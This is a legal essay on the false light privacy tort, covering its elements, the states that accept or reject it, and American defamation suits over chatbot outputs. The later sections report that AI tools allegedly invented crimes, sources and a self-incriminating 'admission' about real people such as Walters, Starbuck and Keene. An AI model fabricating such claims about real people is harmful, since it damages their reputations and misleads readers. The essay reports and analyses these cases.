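Courts judge offence by a reasonable person's reaction, not by that of an unusually sensitive plaintiff. Under the Institute's commentary, the tort covers only major misrepresentations of someone's character, history, activities or beliefs. Unimportant errors, such as a wrong address or starting date for a job, do not qualify even if the publisher makes them deliberately. In one of the commentary's illustrations, a magazine prints an inferior poem under a renowned poet's name. The poet can sue for false light whether or not the poem is bad enough to make the attribution libellous.

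The portrayal need not accuse anyone of anything. Margaret Cantrell's husband died in 1967 when the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River collapsed. Five months later Joseph Eszterhas, a reporter for the Cleveland Plain Dealer, visited the family's home while she was out and talked to her children. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing Co*, Eszterhas wrote as though she had been there. The article described her "mask of non-expression", called her proud, and reported her as saying that the family had refused money from townspeople.

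None of this was disgraceful, and refusing charity might even be admirable. But Eszterhas also exaggerated the family's poverty and the dirt in their home. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the family complained that the story had made them objects of pity and ridicule. A jury found for them.

Whether pure flattery can be highly offensive is less certain. The U.S. Supreme Court remarked in a footnote to *Hill* that false matter "might even be laudatory" and still justify an award, and cited Spahn's case as an example. But New York's statute did not require offence. Spahn had to show that the book used his name for trade and was substantially fictitious. Under section 652E he would also have had to show that a reasonable person would feel seriously wronged by falsehoods such as an undeserved medal. He might have managed it, since the book also invented scenes from his marriage and his relationship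 with his father, which many people would resent however kindly the author meant them.

Courts also describe the required degree of offence differently. In *Chipola*, the New Jersey Supreme Court quoted the Restatement's "highly offensive" and then explained it with an older formula, that the material must be "objectionable to the ordinary person under the circumstances". Taken literally, the older formula is much easier to meet, because an ordinary person may object to things that are not highly offensive, including an invented quotation on a dull subject. The difference did not affect the outcome of the case.

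### Fault

Section 652E requires that the publisher knew of, or was reckless about, both the falsity of the material and the false light in which it places the plaintiff. Lawyers call this state of mind *actual malice*, though it has nothing to do with spite. Recklessness here is narrower than in ordinary speech and does not include mere carelessness. In *Masson*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated its earlier definitions, under which the publisher must have had serious doubts about the truth or been highly aware that the material was probably false.

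The requirement comes from *Hill*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and the press, bars damages for false reports on matters of public interest unless the publisher knew the report was false or was reckless about whether it was. A free press will make honest mistakes, and publishers who fear paying for them will avoid true stories too. The court thought negligence an especially poor standard when a statement is not defamatory, because an editor can't tell from the statement that an error could hurt someone.

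The evidence about Life could have supported either side. The article's editor had clippings in his file showing that the real incident was not violent, and another, written by Hayes, saying that the play drew on several cases. A draft had called the play "somewhat fictionalized", but a research assistant put a question mark over those words and they were left out of the published article. But a photographer had told the editor that the play was substantially connected to a real incident near Philadelphia, and Hayes had helped arrange the use of the house. The editor never asked Hayes how far the play followed the facts, but insisted that he believed the Hills' experience was the play's "heart and soul". The trial judge had not told the jury that it needed to find knowledge or recklessness, so the court reversed the judgment for Hill.

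It also sent Spahn's case back to New York. In *Spahn v. Julian Messner, Inc.* (1967), the majority of the New York Court of Appeals read the new requirement into the statute and found that Spahn had easily met it. Shapiro knew that the conversations had never taken place, because he had made them up. The defendants replied that invented dialogue was normal in children's books, and cited a critic who considered it mandatory if a biography was to compete with television. The majority regarded this as an excuse for knowing falsehood rather than a denial of it. Shapiro also hadn't interviewed Spahn or anyone in Spahn's family, and had relied mainly on newspaper and magazine clippings.

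Judge Bergan's dissent contains the best argument against this result. Every author of fiction knows that the story did not happen, so a test of knowing falsehood, applied mechanically, would make all fiction about real people actionable. Bergan would have let a public figure sue over fiction only if it caused actual damage. The majority could answer that Shapiro's book purported to be a biography and that its young readers had no reason to think otherwise. That answer works for *The Warren Spahn Story*, but it makes liability depend heavily on how an author presents the work.

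The verdict for the Cantrells also met the requirement. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing Co* (1974) called the passages implying that Margaret Cantrell had been present "calculated falsehoods". An appeals court had thrown out the verdict because the trial judge found no malice and refused punitive damages. But the trial judge had meant malice in the traditional sense, which concerns the defendant's attitude to the plaintiff's privacy. Eszterhas could lack that kind of malice and still know that he had never spoken to Cantrell. The newspaper was also liable, whether or not its editors knew, because Eszterhas had written the story as part of his job.

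### The unsettled standard for private plaintiffs

Hill and Cantrell were private people who were in the news because of misfortune. Private people now have less to prove in defamation cases than politicians or celebrities do. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court held that states may let them recover by proving that publishers were negligent, without proving that publishers knew the statement was false or were reckless about whether it was true.

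It is unsettled whether the same is true of false light. *Cantrell* came about six months after *Gertz* and was a natural case for settling the question, but the court declined because the jury had already applied the stricter standard and neither side had objected. In a caveat to section 652E, the Institute took no position on whether negligence could ever be enough.

State courts therefore apply different fault standards. Many apply the text of section 652E to every plaintiff, as the Ohio Supreme Court did when it adopted the tort in *Welling v. Weinfeld* (2007). The Tennessee Supreme Court requires public figures, and private people portrayed in connection with a matter of public concern, to prove that the defendant acted with knowledge or recklessness. Private people who complain about a matter of private concern need to prove only negligence.

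A private person suffers no less than a celebrity from a false story and has less chance to correct it, which favours the lower standard. The argument in *Hill* favours the higher one. An editor who reads that a man is a drug dealer knows that a mistake would be serious and can check, but has much less reason to check a statement that a widow was at home for an interview. Tennessee's compromise is sensible on free speech grounds, but it does not really answer this argument, because an editor has no more warning of a harmless-looking error when the subject is private.

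### Distress, damages and who can sue

The U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Hill* that the main injury in privacy cases of this kind is mental distress at public exposure, although damage to reputation can add to it. Cantrell and her son claimed damages for outrage, shame and humiliation, and received $60,000. A jury awarded Hill $75,000, including $25,000 in punitive damages. A second hearing reduced the total to $30,000, and he later lost the entire award.

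Distress has no market price, and these sums give little guidance on how to calculate damages for it. Plaintiffs whose distress comes from a damaged reputation can sue for both false light and defamation over the same publication, but they can recover damages only once.

Because the injury is to feelings, only a living human being can suffer it. The New York statute protects "any living person", and section 652I of the Restatement limits false light to living individuals. A company can't sue for false light, though it can sue for defamation. Relatives can't sue on behalf of someone who has died, but they can sue for themselves if the portrayal also places them in a false light. Cantrell sued over what Eszterhas wrote about her and her household, not about her husband.

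The two torts compare as follows.

| | False light | Defamation |
|---|---|---|
| Main injury | Distress at a false portrayal | Loss of reputation |
| Audience | The public at large | One person other than the subject |
| Content | A false impression that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person, even if it is not discreditable | A false statement of fact that injures reputation |
| Fault towards public figures | Knowledge or recklessness | Knowledge or recklessness |
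| Fault towards private people | Knowledge or recklessness under section 652E, but negligence in some states and situations | Usually negligence |
| Who can sue | Living people | Living people and organisations such as companies |
| Time limit in New Jersey | One year | One year |

### Chipola and the time limit

New Jersey gives people one year to sue for defamation and two years to sue for personal injury. Its legislature never said which limit applies to false light. Chipola sued 23 months after Flannery's remarks, so the suit could proceed only if the two-year limit applied.

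Chipola argued that courts should look at the injury, because false light compensates for distress, which is more like a personal injury than a lost reputation. In August 2025 the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously chose a one-year limit. It looked mainly at the defendant's conduct, which in both false light and defamation is publishing false statements about someone. It added that a longer limit would let plaintiffs escape the deadline for defamation by renaming their claims. The legislature had kept that deadline short to protect speech.

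Chipola was a poor plaintiff to argue that false light involves a different injury from defamation. An accusation of drug dealing is plainly defamatory, and his complaint mentioned damage to his reputation six times. Someone like Spahn, who was credited with an invented medal and suffered no loss of reputation, would have had a stronger argument. The court nevertheless stated its rule for false light claims in general. It also quoted a California decision for the proposition that most courts apply the restrictions of defamation law to false light claims "based on a defamatory publication". That proposition is narrower and leaves room for a different rule where nobody's reputation has suffered.

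Two journalism organisations asked the court to go further and abolish the tort, which courts in some other states have refused to recognise. The court declined to consider this because neither Chipola nor Flannery had raised it.

### The next Restatement

The American Law Institute is replacing its 1977 text with *Torts: Defamation and Privacy*, which will be part of the Restatement (Third). In 2026 the members approved a first draft of 14 sections, subject to amendments. All 14 concern defamation, including publication, defamation by implication, defamation of legal entities and of the dead, and fault. The project will also cover privacy, but the approved draft has no section on false light.

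The draft's treatment of publication may still influence false light. Robert Post, one of the two law professors leading the project, told The ALI Adviser, the Institute's blog, that people do not publish a defamatory statement unless they know the content of what they pass on. He also said the draft changes the old rule for distributors such as libraries, which had to withdraw a book after a complaint or be prepared to defend it in court. The draft leaves out the constitutional requirements that began with *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 case from which *Hill* took its standard of fault. If the privacy chapters do the same, they may not settle what a private plaintiff must prove.

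## American states that reject false light, and their reasons

Most American states recognise false light, but the highest courts of North Carolina, Texas, Minnesota, Colorado and Florida have rejected it. They object mainly that it duplicates defamation without defamation's limits. They also think that the "highly offensive" test is too vague, and that publishers who cannot tell what it forbids will hold back true stories.

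### Which states reject it

The fullest list of states' positions on false light is in Justice Drowota's (2001) opinion in *Charmaine West, et al. v. Media General Convergence, Inc, et al*, by which Tennessee adopted the tort. Since then, Colorado rejected false light in 2002, Ohio adopted it in 2007, and Florida, which Drowota had counted as an adopter, rejected it in 2008. With those three changes, 29 states and the District of Columbia recognise the tort and 12 states do not.

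| Position by 2008 | States |
|---|---|
| Recognise false light | Alabama, Arizona, Arkansas, California, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Illinois, Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky, Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, New Jersey, New Mexico, Ohio, Oklahoma, Oregon, Pennsylvania, South Dakota, Tennessee, Utah, Washington, West Virginia, and the District of Columbia |
| Highest court rejected it outright | Colorado, Florida, Minnesota, North Carolina, Texas |
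| Privacy statute that leaves it out | New York, Virginia, Wisconsin |
| Courts had declined to recognise it, some only on the facts before them | Massachusetts, Missouri, North Dakota, South Carolina |
| Not on Drowota's list | Alaska, Delaware, Hawaii, Michigan, Nevada, New Hampshire, Rhode Island, Vermont, Wyoming |

Courts may have changed their positions since 2008, so the table is only a starting point for anyone who wants to sue today. Even then, lawyers' counts differed. When Colorado rejected the tort, a dissenting judge named only three other states that had rejected it entirely, while Tannenbaum (2002), in *A recent decision calls false light outdated*, counted nine. The higher count presumably includes courts that had declined to adopt the tort without ruling it out permanently.

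New York's highest court held in 1993 that the statute Spahn relied on does not allow a separate false light claim. The statute does not cover an invented quote that nobody used for advertising or trade. Nebraska also protects privacy by statute, but its legislature included false light.

### Four rejections

The North Carolina Supreme Court issued the first major rejection of false light in *Renwick v. News and Observer Publishing Co.* (1984), a case that was nearly about false attribution. Two newspapers had printed an editorial about Hayden Renwick, an associate dean at the University of North Carolina. According to the editorial, Renwick had said in a 1978 article that the university denied admission to about 800 black students over three years. Renwick complained that this was false and that the editorial made him look like an extremist and a liar.

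The majority held that it was not defamatory to say that Renwick had written such an article, even if he had not, so he had no remedy in defamation. It then refused to recognise false light, the one tort that might have given him a remedy. A dissenting justice would have let that claim proceed.

Texas rejected false light by a 5–4 vote in *Cain v. Hearst* (1994). Clyde Cain, a prisoner serving life for murder, sued because the Houston Chronicle had called him a member of the "Dixie Mafia" and reported that he might have killed as many as eight people. Both statements would be defamatory if false, but the time limit for libel was one year, and Cain had sued after a year and a half. Justice Gonzalez wrote for the majority that false light nearly duplicated defamation but lacked its restrictions.

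Minnesota followed Texas in rejecting false light, though falsehood was a side issue in the case. Elli Lake and Melissa Weber had taken holiday film to a Wal-Mart photo lab, and a photograph of them naked in the shower later circulated in their community. Chief Justice Blatz (1998), in *Lake vs. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc*, accepted the other three privacy torts for the first time but declined to recognise false light "at this time".

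The Colorado Supreme Court decided *Denver Publishing v. Bueno* (2002) after a jury had awarded Eddie Bueno about $106,500, half of it in punitive damages, over a story in the Rocky Mountain News. The four-page story was headed "Denver's Biggest Crime Family" and had photographs of 18 siblings arranged around their parents' wedding picture. Bueno, the eldest, had left home at 13 and had no part in his siblings' crimes. The story said he had stayed out of trouble, but only seven paragraphs from the end.

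The court overturned the award by four votes to three. It reasoned that if the story portrayed Bueno as a criminal, he should sue for defamation, although the trial judge had dismissed that claim. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2003), an appeals court ruled that a jury should hear the defamation claim, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene in April 2003, more than eight years after the story was published.

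### The conversion that Edith Rapp denied

Edith Rapp was Jewish, and her stepson Bruce worked for Jews for Jesus, a missionary organisation that urges Jews to accept Jesus. In its newsletter, Bruce described a visit to his sick father in Florida. He wrote that Rapp had listened to their conversations, begun to ask questions about Jesus, and cried. By his account, when he asked whether she wanted to seek forgiveness and accept Jesus, she "said yes!" and repeated a prayer with him. He asked readers to pray for her faith to grow. One of Rapp's relatives saw the newsletter online.

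Rapp said she had neither joined the organisation nor adopted its beliefs. She sued for false light, defamation and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The trial court dismissed the whole case, so the higher courts had to decide only whether her allegations, if true, would entitle her to sue.

The appeals court thought the newsletter could not be defamatory, because the "common mind" would not hate, distrust or ridicule Rapp for what the story described. But it thought the newsletter could place her in a false light. A false report of someone's religion seriously misrepresents her beliefs, as a false report of her political party would. On that view, the tort is meant for people like Rapp, because the story misrepresented her badly without disgracing her in most people's eyes. The court was unsure whether Florida recognised false light, so it asked the state's Supreme Court.

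Justice Pariente (2008), in *Jews For Jesus, Inc. v. Edith Rapp*, wrote that Florida does not recognize false light. The court reasoned that two rules of defamation law, which the opinion describes, made false light largely unnecessary.

*Defamation by implication* makes a publisher liable for true statements arranged or cut to imply something false and defamatory. The publisher can defend itself by proving that the implication is true. In an earlier Florida case, a broadcast combined an interview with a man's former wife with stories about women whose partners had abused or killed them. Everything it said about him was true, but he claimed that the combination made him look like an abuser. False light is therefore not the only claim that covers misleading arrangements of facts. Defamation by implication did not help Rapp, however, who said that the statements themselves were false.

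The other rule, which did help her, is that a statement can be defamatory if it would lower someone in the eyes of a "substantial and respectable minority" of the community. Pariente relied on a 1909 U.S. Supreme Court decision about a woman whose picture had appeared in an advertisement without her permission. The Court said that liability "is not a question of a majority vote". The minority cannot be just a few individuals with peculiar views.

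In *Rapp v. Jews for Jesus, Inc.* (2009), the Florida District Court of Appeal applied the new standard and allowed Rapp's defamation claim to proceed. Presumably many Jews would think less of a Jewish woman who had joined Jews for Jesus.

Florida's approach treats an injury to Rapp's identity as an injury to her reputation, and it gives her a claim only if someone respectable disapproves of what was reported about her. If everyone she knew had welcomed the news, she would have had no claim, even though the newsletter would have misrepresented her just as badly. Pariente accepted that some people might be wronged and have no remedy, but called their interest "too tenuous" to justify the risk to free speech. Any remedy would have to come from the legislature, which had studied false light in 2007 but taken no action.

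It is also unclear whether Florida's approach protects speech better. Justice Wells agreed with rejecting false light but objected that nobody could say how many people make a "substantial" minority or what makes one "respectable". The Digital Media Law Project's *Rapp v. Jews for Jesus, Rehnquist in Brennan's Robes* complained that the court undid most of the press's victory by expanding defamation.

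### Overlap with defamation

All five courts relied heavily on the overlap between false light and defamation. The Florida court cited a 1992 article by J. Clark Kelso, who reviewed about 600 false light cases and found "not even a single good case" in which the tort added anything distinctive. The justices said they also knew of no case in which a higher court had upheld a judgment based on false light alone. Margaret Cantrell's case seems to be one of the rare exceptions, since she sued for invasion of privacy and the U.S. Supreme Court restored her verdict.

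Gary Schwartz defended a limited version of the tort in a 1991 article. The Colorado Supreme Court drew on his article to describe two kinds of falsehood that defamation law may not cover. The first is a false claim about something intimate but not shameful, such as that a person is poor, terminally ill or a victim of sexual harassment. The second makes a person look better than they are, as the Bronze Star invented for Spahn did. The court called these a "decidedly narrow band of cases" and thought that other torts would cover most of them.

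That last claim is doubtful for invented quotes. The Colorado court suggested suing over disclosure of private facts, but that requires the facts to be true. It also suggested appropriation, which requires the publisher to have used the person's likeness for gain, and outrageous conduct, which requires severe distress. The quotes that Ars Technica attributed to Shambaugh would probably meet none of these requirements.

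Drowota gave the example of a Democrat who signs a petition to nominate a candidate, discovers that the candidate is a Republican and asks to have his name removed. The organiser refuses and keeps circulating the petition. Supporting a Republican is not disgraceful, so defamation law is of little use to him, but the petition misrepresents his beliefs.

Chief Justice Mullarkey, dissenting in *Bueno*, pointed out that courts already manage overlapping claims in other areas. Someone injured by a faulty product can sue for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty at the same time.

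The overlap between false light and defamation is a problem only for courts, which have to hear two claims about one publication and avoid awarding damages twice for the same injury. A rule of conduct can forbid damaging falsehoods and other serious misrepresentations together. The scarcity of successful false light lawsuits is also a weak objection to such a rule, since it may only show that few people find it worth suing when they have lost neither work nor reputation.

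### Avoiding the limits on defamation suits

Even Prosser worried, in his 1960 article on privacy, that false light might end up "swallowing up and engulfing the whole law of public defamation". Legislatures and courts had restricted defamation suits for good reasons, and plaintiffs could escape those restrictions by calling the same complaint false light.

Joe Anderson, a Florida contractor who had shot his wife in a hunting accident, sued for false light over a newspaper article that he claimed implied he had murdered her. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Florida court knocks out false light claims* reports that a jury awarded him $18 million, but an appeals court reversed the decision. According to Pariente, the appeals court found that he had chosen false light to avoid the shorter time limit for defamation.

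Florida also requires plaintiffs to give a newspaper or broadcaster five days' notice before suing it for defamation. It limits their damages if the outlet made an honest mistake on reasonable grounds and promptly published a full correction. Gonzalez listed Texas's protections for accounts of government proceedings and for fair comment on official acts, and noted that an apology or correction can reduce damages.

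States can apply the same limits to false light, as Tennessee, Utah and West Virginia did with defamation's privileges and New Jersey has since done with the time limit. Gonzalez replied that a separate tort would then serve "no useful purpose". That is true for claims like Anderson's, which defamation already covers, but the Democrat would still need false light, even with a shorter deadline.

The Florida court also overstated the difference between false light and defamation when it said that false light lacks many of the protections for speech. Under the court's own list of elements, false light has a stricter fault requirement than defamation when the plaintiff is a private person, so it protects publishers better on that point.

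The protection for accounts of official proceedings has a direct counterpart in a rule about what a model should write, unlike deadlines, notice periods and limits on damages. People need to be able to read that prosecutors have charged someone with fraud, even if the charge later turns out to be wrong, so a rule for models would have to distinguish reporting an accusation from making one.

### A vague test of offence

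The Colorado court thought a publisher can recognise a statement that would damage someone's reputation but has to guess what a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The answer might vary from town to town, or between 1962 and 2002. Gonzalez compared the test to laws so vague that people must guess at their meaning. A footnote in the Texas opinion gives the example of a photograph of a protest, over which any bystander who disagreed with the protesters might sue.

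Mullarkey replied that reputation varies with time and place in the same way. A false report that someone is divorced would have been much more damaging in 1950 than it would be now. Drowota added that the word "highly" keeps trivial complaints out of court, including most complaints about flattery. Justice Hightower, dissenting in *Cain*, observed that juries constantly decide what is reasonable, and that Texas had recently adopted another tort based on outrageous conduct despite similar complaints about vagueness.

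These replies show that offence is not the only vague standard. But the long history of defamation cases gives editors some idea of where the limits of defamation are, and they have fewer decided cases to guide them on false light.

This objection also counts against a rule of conduct, probably more than it does against the tort. A jury considers one portrayal after publication and can hear the plaintiff explain why it hurt, while a model has to decide in advance, often about someone it knows little about and for readers it cannot identify. Rapp's case shows how easily a model could misjudge, since the story of her conversion would seem like praise to many Christian readers. Florida's community standard suggests a partial remedy, which is to consider how a portrayal would look both to the average reader and to people who share the subject's background and commitments.

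### Chilled speech

The courts' last objection is that publishers who fear false light suits will leave out true stories along with false ones. The North Carolina majority repeated the warning in *Hill* about the "impossible burden" of verifying every fact connected with a person's name. It also quoted James Madison's view that it is better to leave a few "noxious branches" on the press than to injure the healthy ones by pruning. Gonzalez argued that an editor can watch for statements that harm reputations, but that under false light any fact, however innocent it looks, might lead to a lawsuit.

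Hightower answered that this ignored the tort's requirements that the portrayal be seriously offensive and that the defendant know it is false or be reckless about whether it is. He also asked what society gains from deliberate falsehoods that hurt people. Schwartz likewise thought the fault requirement removed most of the constitutional difficulty.

Diane Zimmerman had argued the opposite in a 1989 article, *False Light Invasion of Privacy: The Light That Failed*. Gonzalez cited its criticism that the U.S. Supreme Court's false light decisions had greatly expanded the speech that the law can punish. Zimmerman concluded that "the wiser course may be for states to eliminate false light altogether", although according to Hightower she would have accepted a version limited to plaintiffs who proved more than mental distress.

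The Ohio Supreme Court considered these reasons in *Welling v. Weinfeld*, which began as a quarrel between neighbours. Someone had thrown a rock through a window of Lauri Weinfeld's party centre. Weinfeld suspected the Wellings' son but had no proof. She distributed handbills offering a $500 reward, both at the bottling plant where the boy and his father worked and at the school the Welling children attended. The handbills did not name the family, so the Wellings' complaint depended mainly on where she distributed them.

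The Ohio Supreme Court called the free speech concerns "overblown", since people sued for false light have at least as much protection as people sued for defamation. It also saw no sign that people with hurt feelings were filing large numbers of lawsuits in states that recognise the tort. Florida's court did not expect a large number of claims either. The courts that rejected false light predicted that it would silence reporters, but they gave no examples of true stories that it had kept out of print.

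A rule against false portrayals by models could also suppress true ones, even though the threat of damages does not deter a model. Developers who trained a model to avoid every risk of misrepresenting people might end up with one that refused to discuss a politician's actual convictions. The best reply from courts that accept false light to the argument that it chills speech is that the tort does not punish honest mistakes. That reply works less well for a rule about models, because hallucinations are errors, and a rule that excused errors would excuse most of what it was meant to prevent.

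## American lawsuits over false statements by chatbots

Most people who sue over a chatbot's false statements sue for defamation. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has followed these suits since the first one, counted nine in American courts by June 2026 in his blog post *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Only *Walters v. OpenAI* seems to have ended in a judgment, and OpenAI won.

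How much a case reveals depends on its stage. A court deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a claim. If the case survives, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses in discovery. The court can then grant summary judgment, without a trial, if the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. OpenAI won *Walters* at summary judgment. Google has lost motions to dismiss in *Starbuck* and *Keene*, so most of what the public knows about those cases is still allegation.

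### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT wrote that the suit accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Lambert explains in *Defamation in the AI Age* that Walters was not a party to the suit and nobody had accused him of either offence. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found the answer suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it was false.

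Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Gwinnett County, Georgia. The company replied that Riehl could not have understood the answer as defamatory and that giving it to him was not publication. The judge let the suit continue in January 2024, as Brown and Hummel (2024) report in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*. In May 2025, after discovery, the court ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the main passages.

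One ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. The lawsuit was more recent than ChatGPT's information, and Riehl had seen OpenAI's repeated warnings about mistakes. He also knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes gave "flat-out fictional responses". A user who knew this would have checked the answer before believing it. Because Riehl did not believe the answer, the court held that it conveyed no defamatory meaning.

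The court also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, which he needed to prove negligence. He argued that it was negligent to release a program that OpenAI knew would hallucinate. The court answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters also had to prove actual malice because he was a public figure, with an audience of 1.2 million for each 15-minute segment of his programme. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce hallucinations and warn users were industry-leading, and Walters did not try to rebut this.

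The last ground was damages. Walters conceded under questioning that he had suffered none, and he could not recover punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

*Walters* is a weak guide to other cases because few plaintiffs will sue over a statement read by someone as sceptical as Riehl, concede that they lost nothing and offer no rebuttal to the company's expert. Goldman's blog also points out that judging OpenAI by industry practice is generous to the company, which is large enough to set that practice.

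### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker in Tennessee, accuses Google in his *Complaint* (2025) of spreading "radioactive lies" about him for nearly two years. He says the problem began in 2023 with Bard, Google's first chatbot, which linked him to a white supremacist and, when asked, argued for his execution. Starbuck complained on X in December 2023 and February 2024, tagging Google executives. A Google employee corresponded with him, then wrote that she had been unable to help and had just resigned. In July and August 2025 he sent two letters that reached Google's legal department.

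The lawsuit concerns 22 statements that Google's later AI tools, not Bard, allegedly made between August 14 and October 17, 2025, after the letters. Nine are about sexual misconduct, four place Starbuck at the January 6 riot at the Capitol, and two mention an ex-wife who does not exist. The last is that he shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Starbuck alleges that the tools also invented sources for their claims. Google does not argue that any of the 22 statements is true.

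Google asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages. Judge Adams rejected all three arguments in July 2026. Delaware's test for surviving dismissal is unusually easy for plaintiffs to meet. Adams had to decide only whether Starbuck could possibly prove his claims, and she took no position on whether they were true.

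Much of Starbuck's evidence comes from the chatbot. He alleges that Google's AI admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that Starbuck was asking the court to trust a program that, by his own account, constantly misrepresented the truth about him. Adams held that she could not assume at this stage that the figure was wrong. But chatbots do not normally have access to records of what they have told other users, so the figure may well be another hallucination.

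Starbuck also alleges that the statements reached his children and colleagues, and that two people approached him about what Google's AI had told them. One apparently believed that he had been at the riot. His lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that the two might be hard to identify. Google has told the court that Starbuck deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and that he has not named anyone they misled, according to Brittain (2025) in Reuters. Starbuck's lawyer called that argument "victim blaming".

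The allegation of malice rests partly on another chatbot's admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes this as a chatbot allegedly informing on its maker. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not rule it out before discovery. A model can fabricate an admission as easily as an assault conviction, and nothing in the ruling suggests that this admission is reliable.

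On damages, Google relied on Tennessee law, which does not presume that a defamatory statement caused harm. Adams replied that in Tennessee a plaintiff can prove harm through humiliation or emotional distress, without financial loss. Starbuck says he fears that someone will attack him or his family over crimes he did not commit. He also says the assassination of the commentator Charlie Kirk has made this fear worse and that the FBI is investigating death threats against him. Adams found these allegations sufficient for now. The case can proceed to discovery, where Starbuck will have to support the allegations with evidence.

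### Keene v. Google

James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to work as an FBI informant in prison and gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. His memoir about the experience became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

Keene alleges that in May and June 2025 Google's AI Overviews described him as serving life without parole. One attributed the sentence to the murders of three women, and another placed him in Butner, North Carolina. The overviews appeared when people searched for his net worth or whether he was still alive, and they cited a Wikipedia page that contained none of these claims. The program probably confused Keene with Hall, though nobody has confirmed this. Keene complained three times, and says that Google apologised each time and blamed its AI.

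On September 14, 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago allowed the case to continue over three of the four overviews. The overview no longer in the case called Keene a convicted drug trafficker, which is much closer to the truth. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reproduces much of the decision.

Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the complaint contains a single count of defamation and adds several statements from 2026. Keene alleges that an overview in June again said he was serving a life sentence in Butner, and that later ones called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". He says he never sold guns and was never a kingpin. He asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page and what looks like $250 million on a later one.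 Google had not responded by mid-October.

### Other defamation suits

Starbuck had earlier sued Meta, whose chatbot had also linked him to the January 6 riot. They settled on undisclosed terms in August 2025, according to The Daily Upside's *When AI Hallucinations Amount to Defamation, Who's Liable?*. The settlement set no legal precedent. Volokh notes in *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) that the Meta case seems to have involved a different model and largely different falsehoods.

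Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, probably has the clearest evidence of loss. It alleges that Google's AI falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices, and cited sources that did not support the claim. Wolf River says customers then cancelled contracts, and it is seeking more than $100 million. Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* quotes the company's founder, Justin Nielsen, as saying that such customers are nearly impossible to win back. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* reports that a federal court returned the case to the Minnesota courts in January 2026 because Google had missed a deadline. The court did not decide whether the statement was libellous.

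*Battle v. Microsoft* concerns Microsoft's search engine, which used GPT-4 to summarise its results and allegedly combined facts about a professor with facts about a convicted terrorist who had a similar name. Wang and Musser describe such a mix-up in *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?* BCLP's *AI and your business libel risks* calls this "libel by juxtaposition", because each fact may be true of somebody. A federal court in Maryland sent the dispute to private arbitration in 2024, which makes a public ruling on the libel claim unlikely.

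In *Murray v. Alphabet*, one of the most recent suits, a Utah man says that Google's AI Overview accused him of sex crimes that no other source mentions, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?*. In two other recent suits, which brought Volokh's count to nine, the AI summaries were based on real documents but allegedly overstated the accusations in them. Newspapers regularly face libel claims over this kind of overstatement. One of the two suits concerns charges that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, brought against Sergii Grybniak.

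### Disclaimers and what readers believe

The three cases with detailed rulings compare as follows.

| | *Walters* | *Starbuck* | *Keene* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Judgment on the evidence | Motion to dismiss denied | Three of four statements survived a motion to dismiss |
| Audience | One journalist | 2,843,917 users, allegedly | Family, friends and acquaintances, allegedly |
| Disclaimers | The reader had seen several | No evidence yet | The parties dispute whether one appeared |
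| Reader's belief | The reader's disbelief defeated the claim | Delaware law does not require belief | An ordinary searcher could take the answer as fact |
| Complaints before the statements | None in evidence | Two public posts and two letters, allegedly | Complaints before the later statements, allegedly |
| Fault | Neither negligence nor actual malice | Actual malice possible if the allegations are true | Keene has to prove actual malice |

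Disclaimers helped OpenAI because they made it less reasonable for Riehl to believe the answer and were evidence that OpenAI had tried to prevent harm. Google has made the same arguments about its own disclaimers, but neither judge has considered them yet because neither knew what any reader had seen. Adams refused to accept Google's own description of its warnings, and Keene's lawyers say no warning appeared in test searches they ran. Google can produce its evidence later.

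Goldman observes on his blog that hardly anyone could win one of these suits if a general warning were enough to defeat it. Google came close to asking for such a rule in *Keene*. It argued in a January 2026 brief that the disclaimers would stop ordinary users from believing that AI Overviews convey facts at all (summarised in Mealey's *Google*, 2026). Durkin set the disclaimers aside but quoted Google's description of its search engine, in which the company promises "relevant and reliable information".

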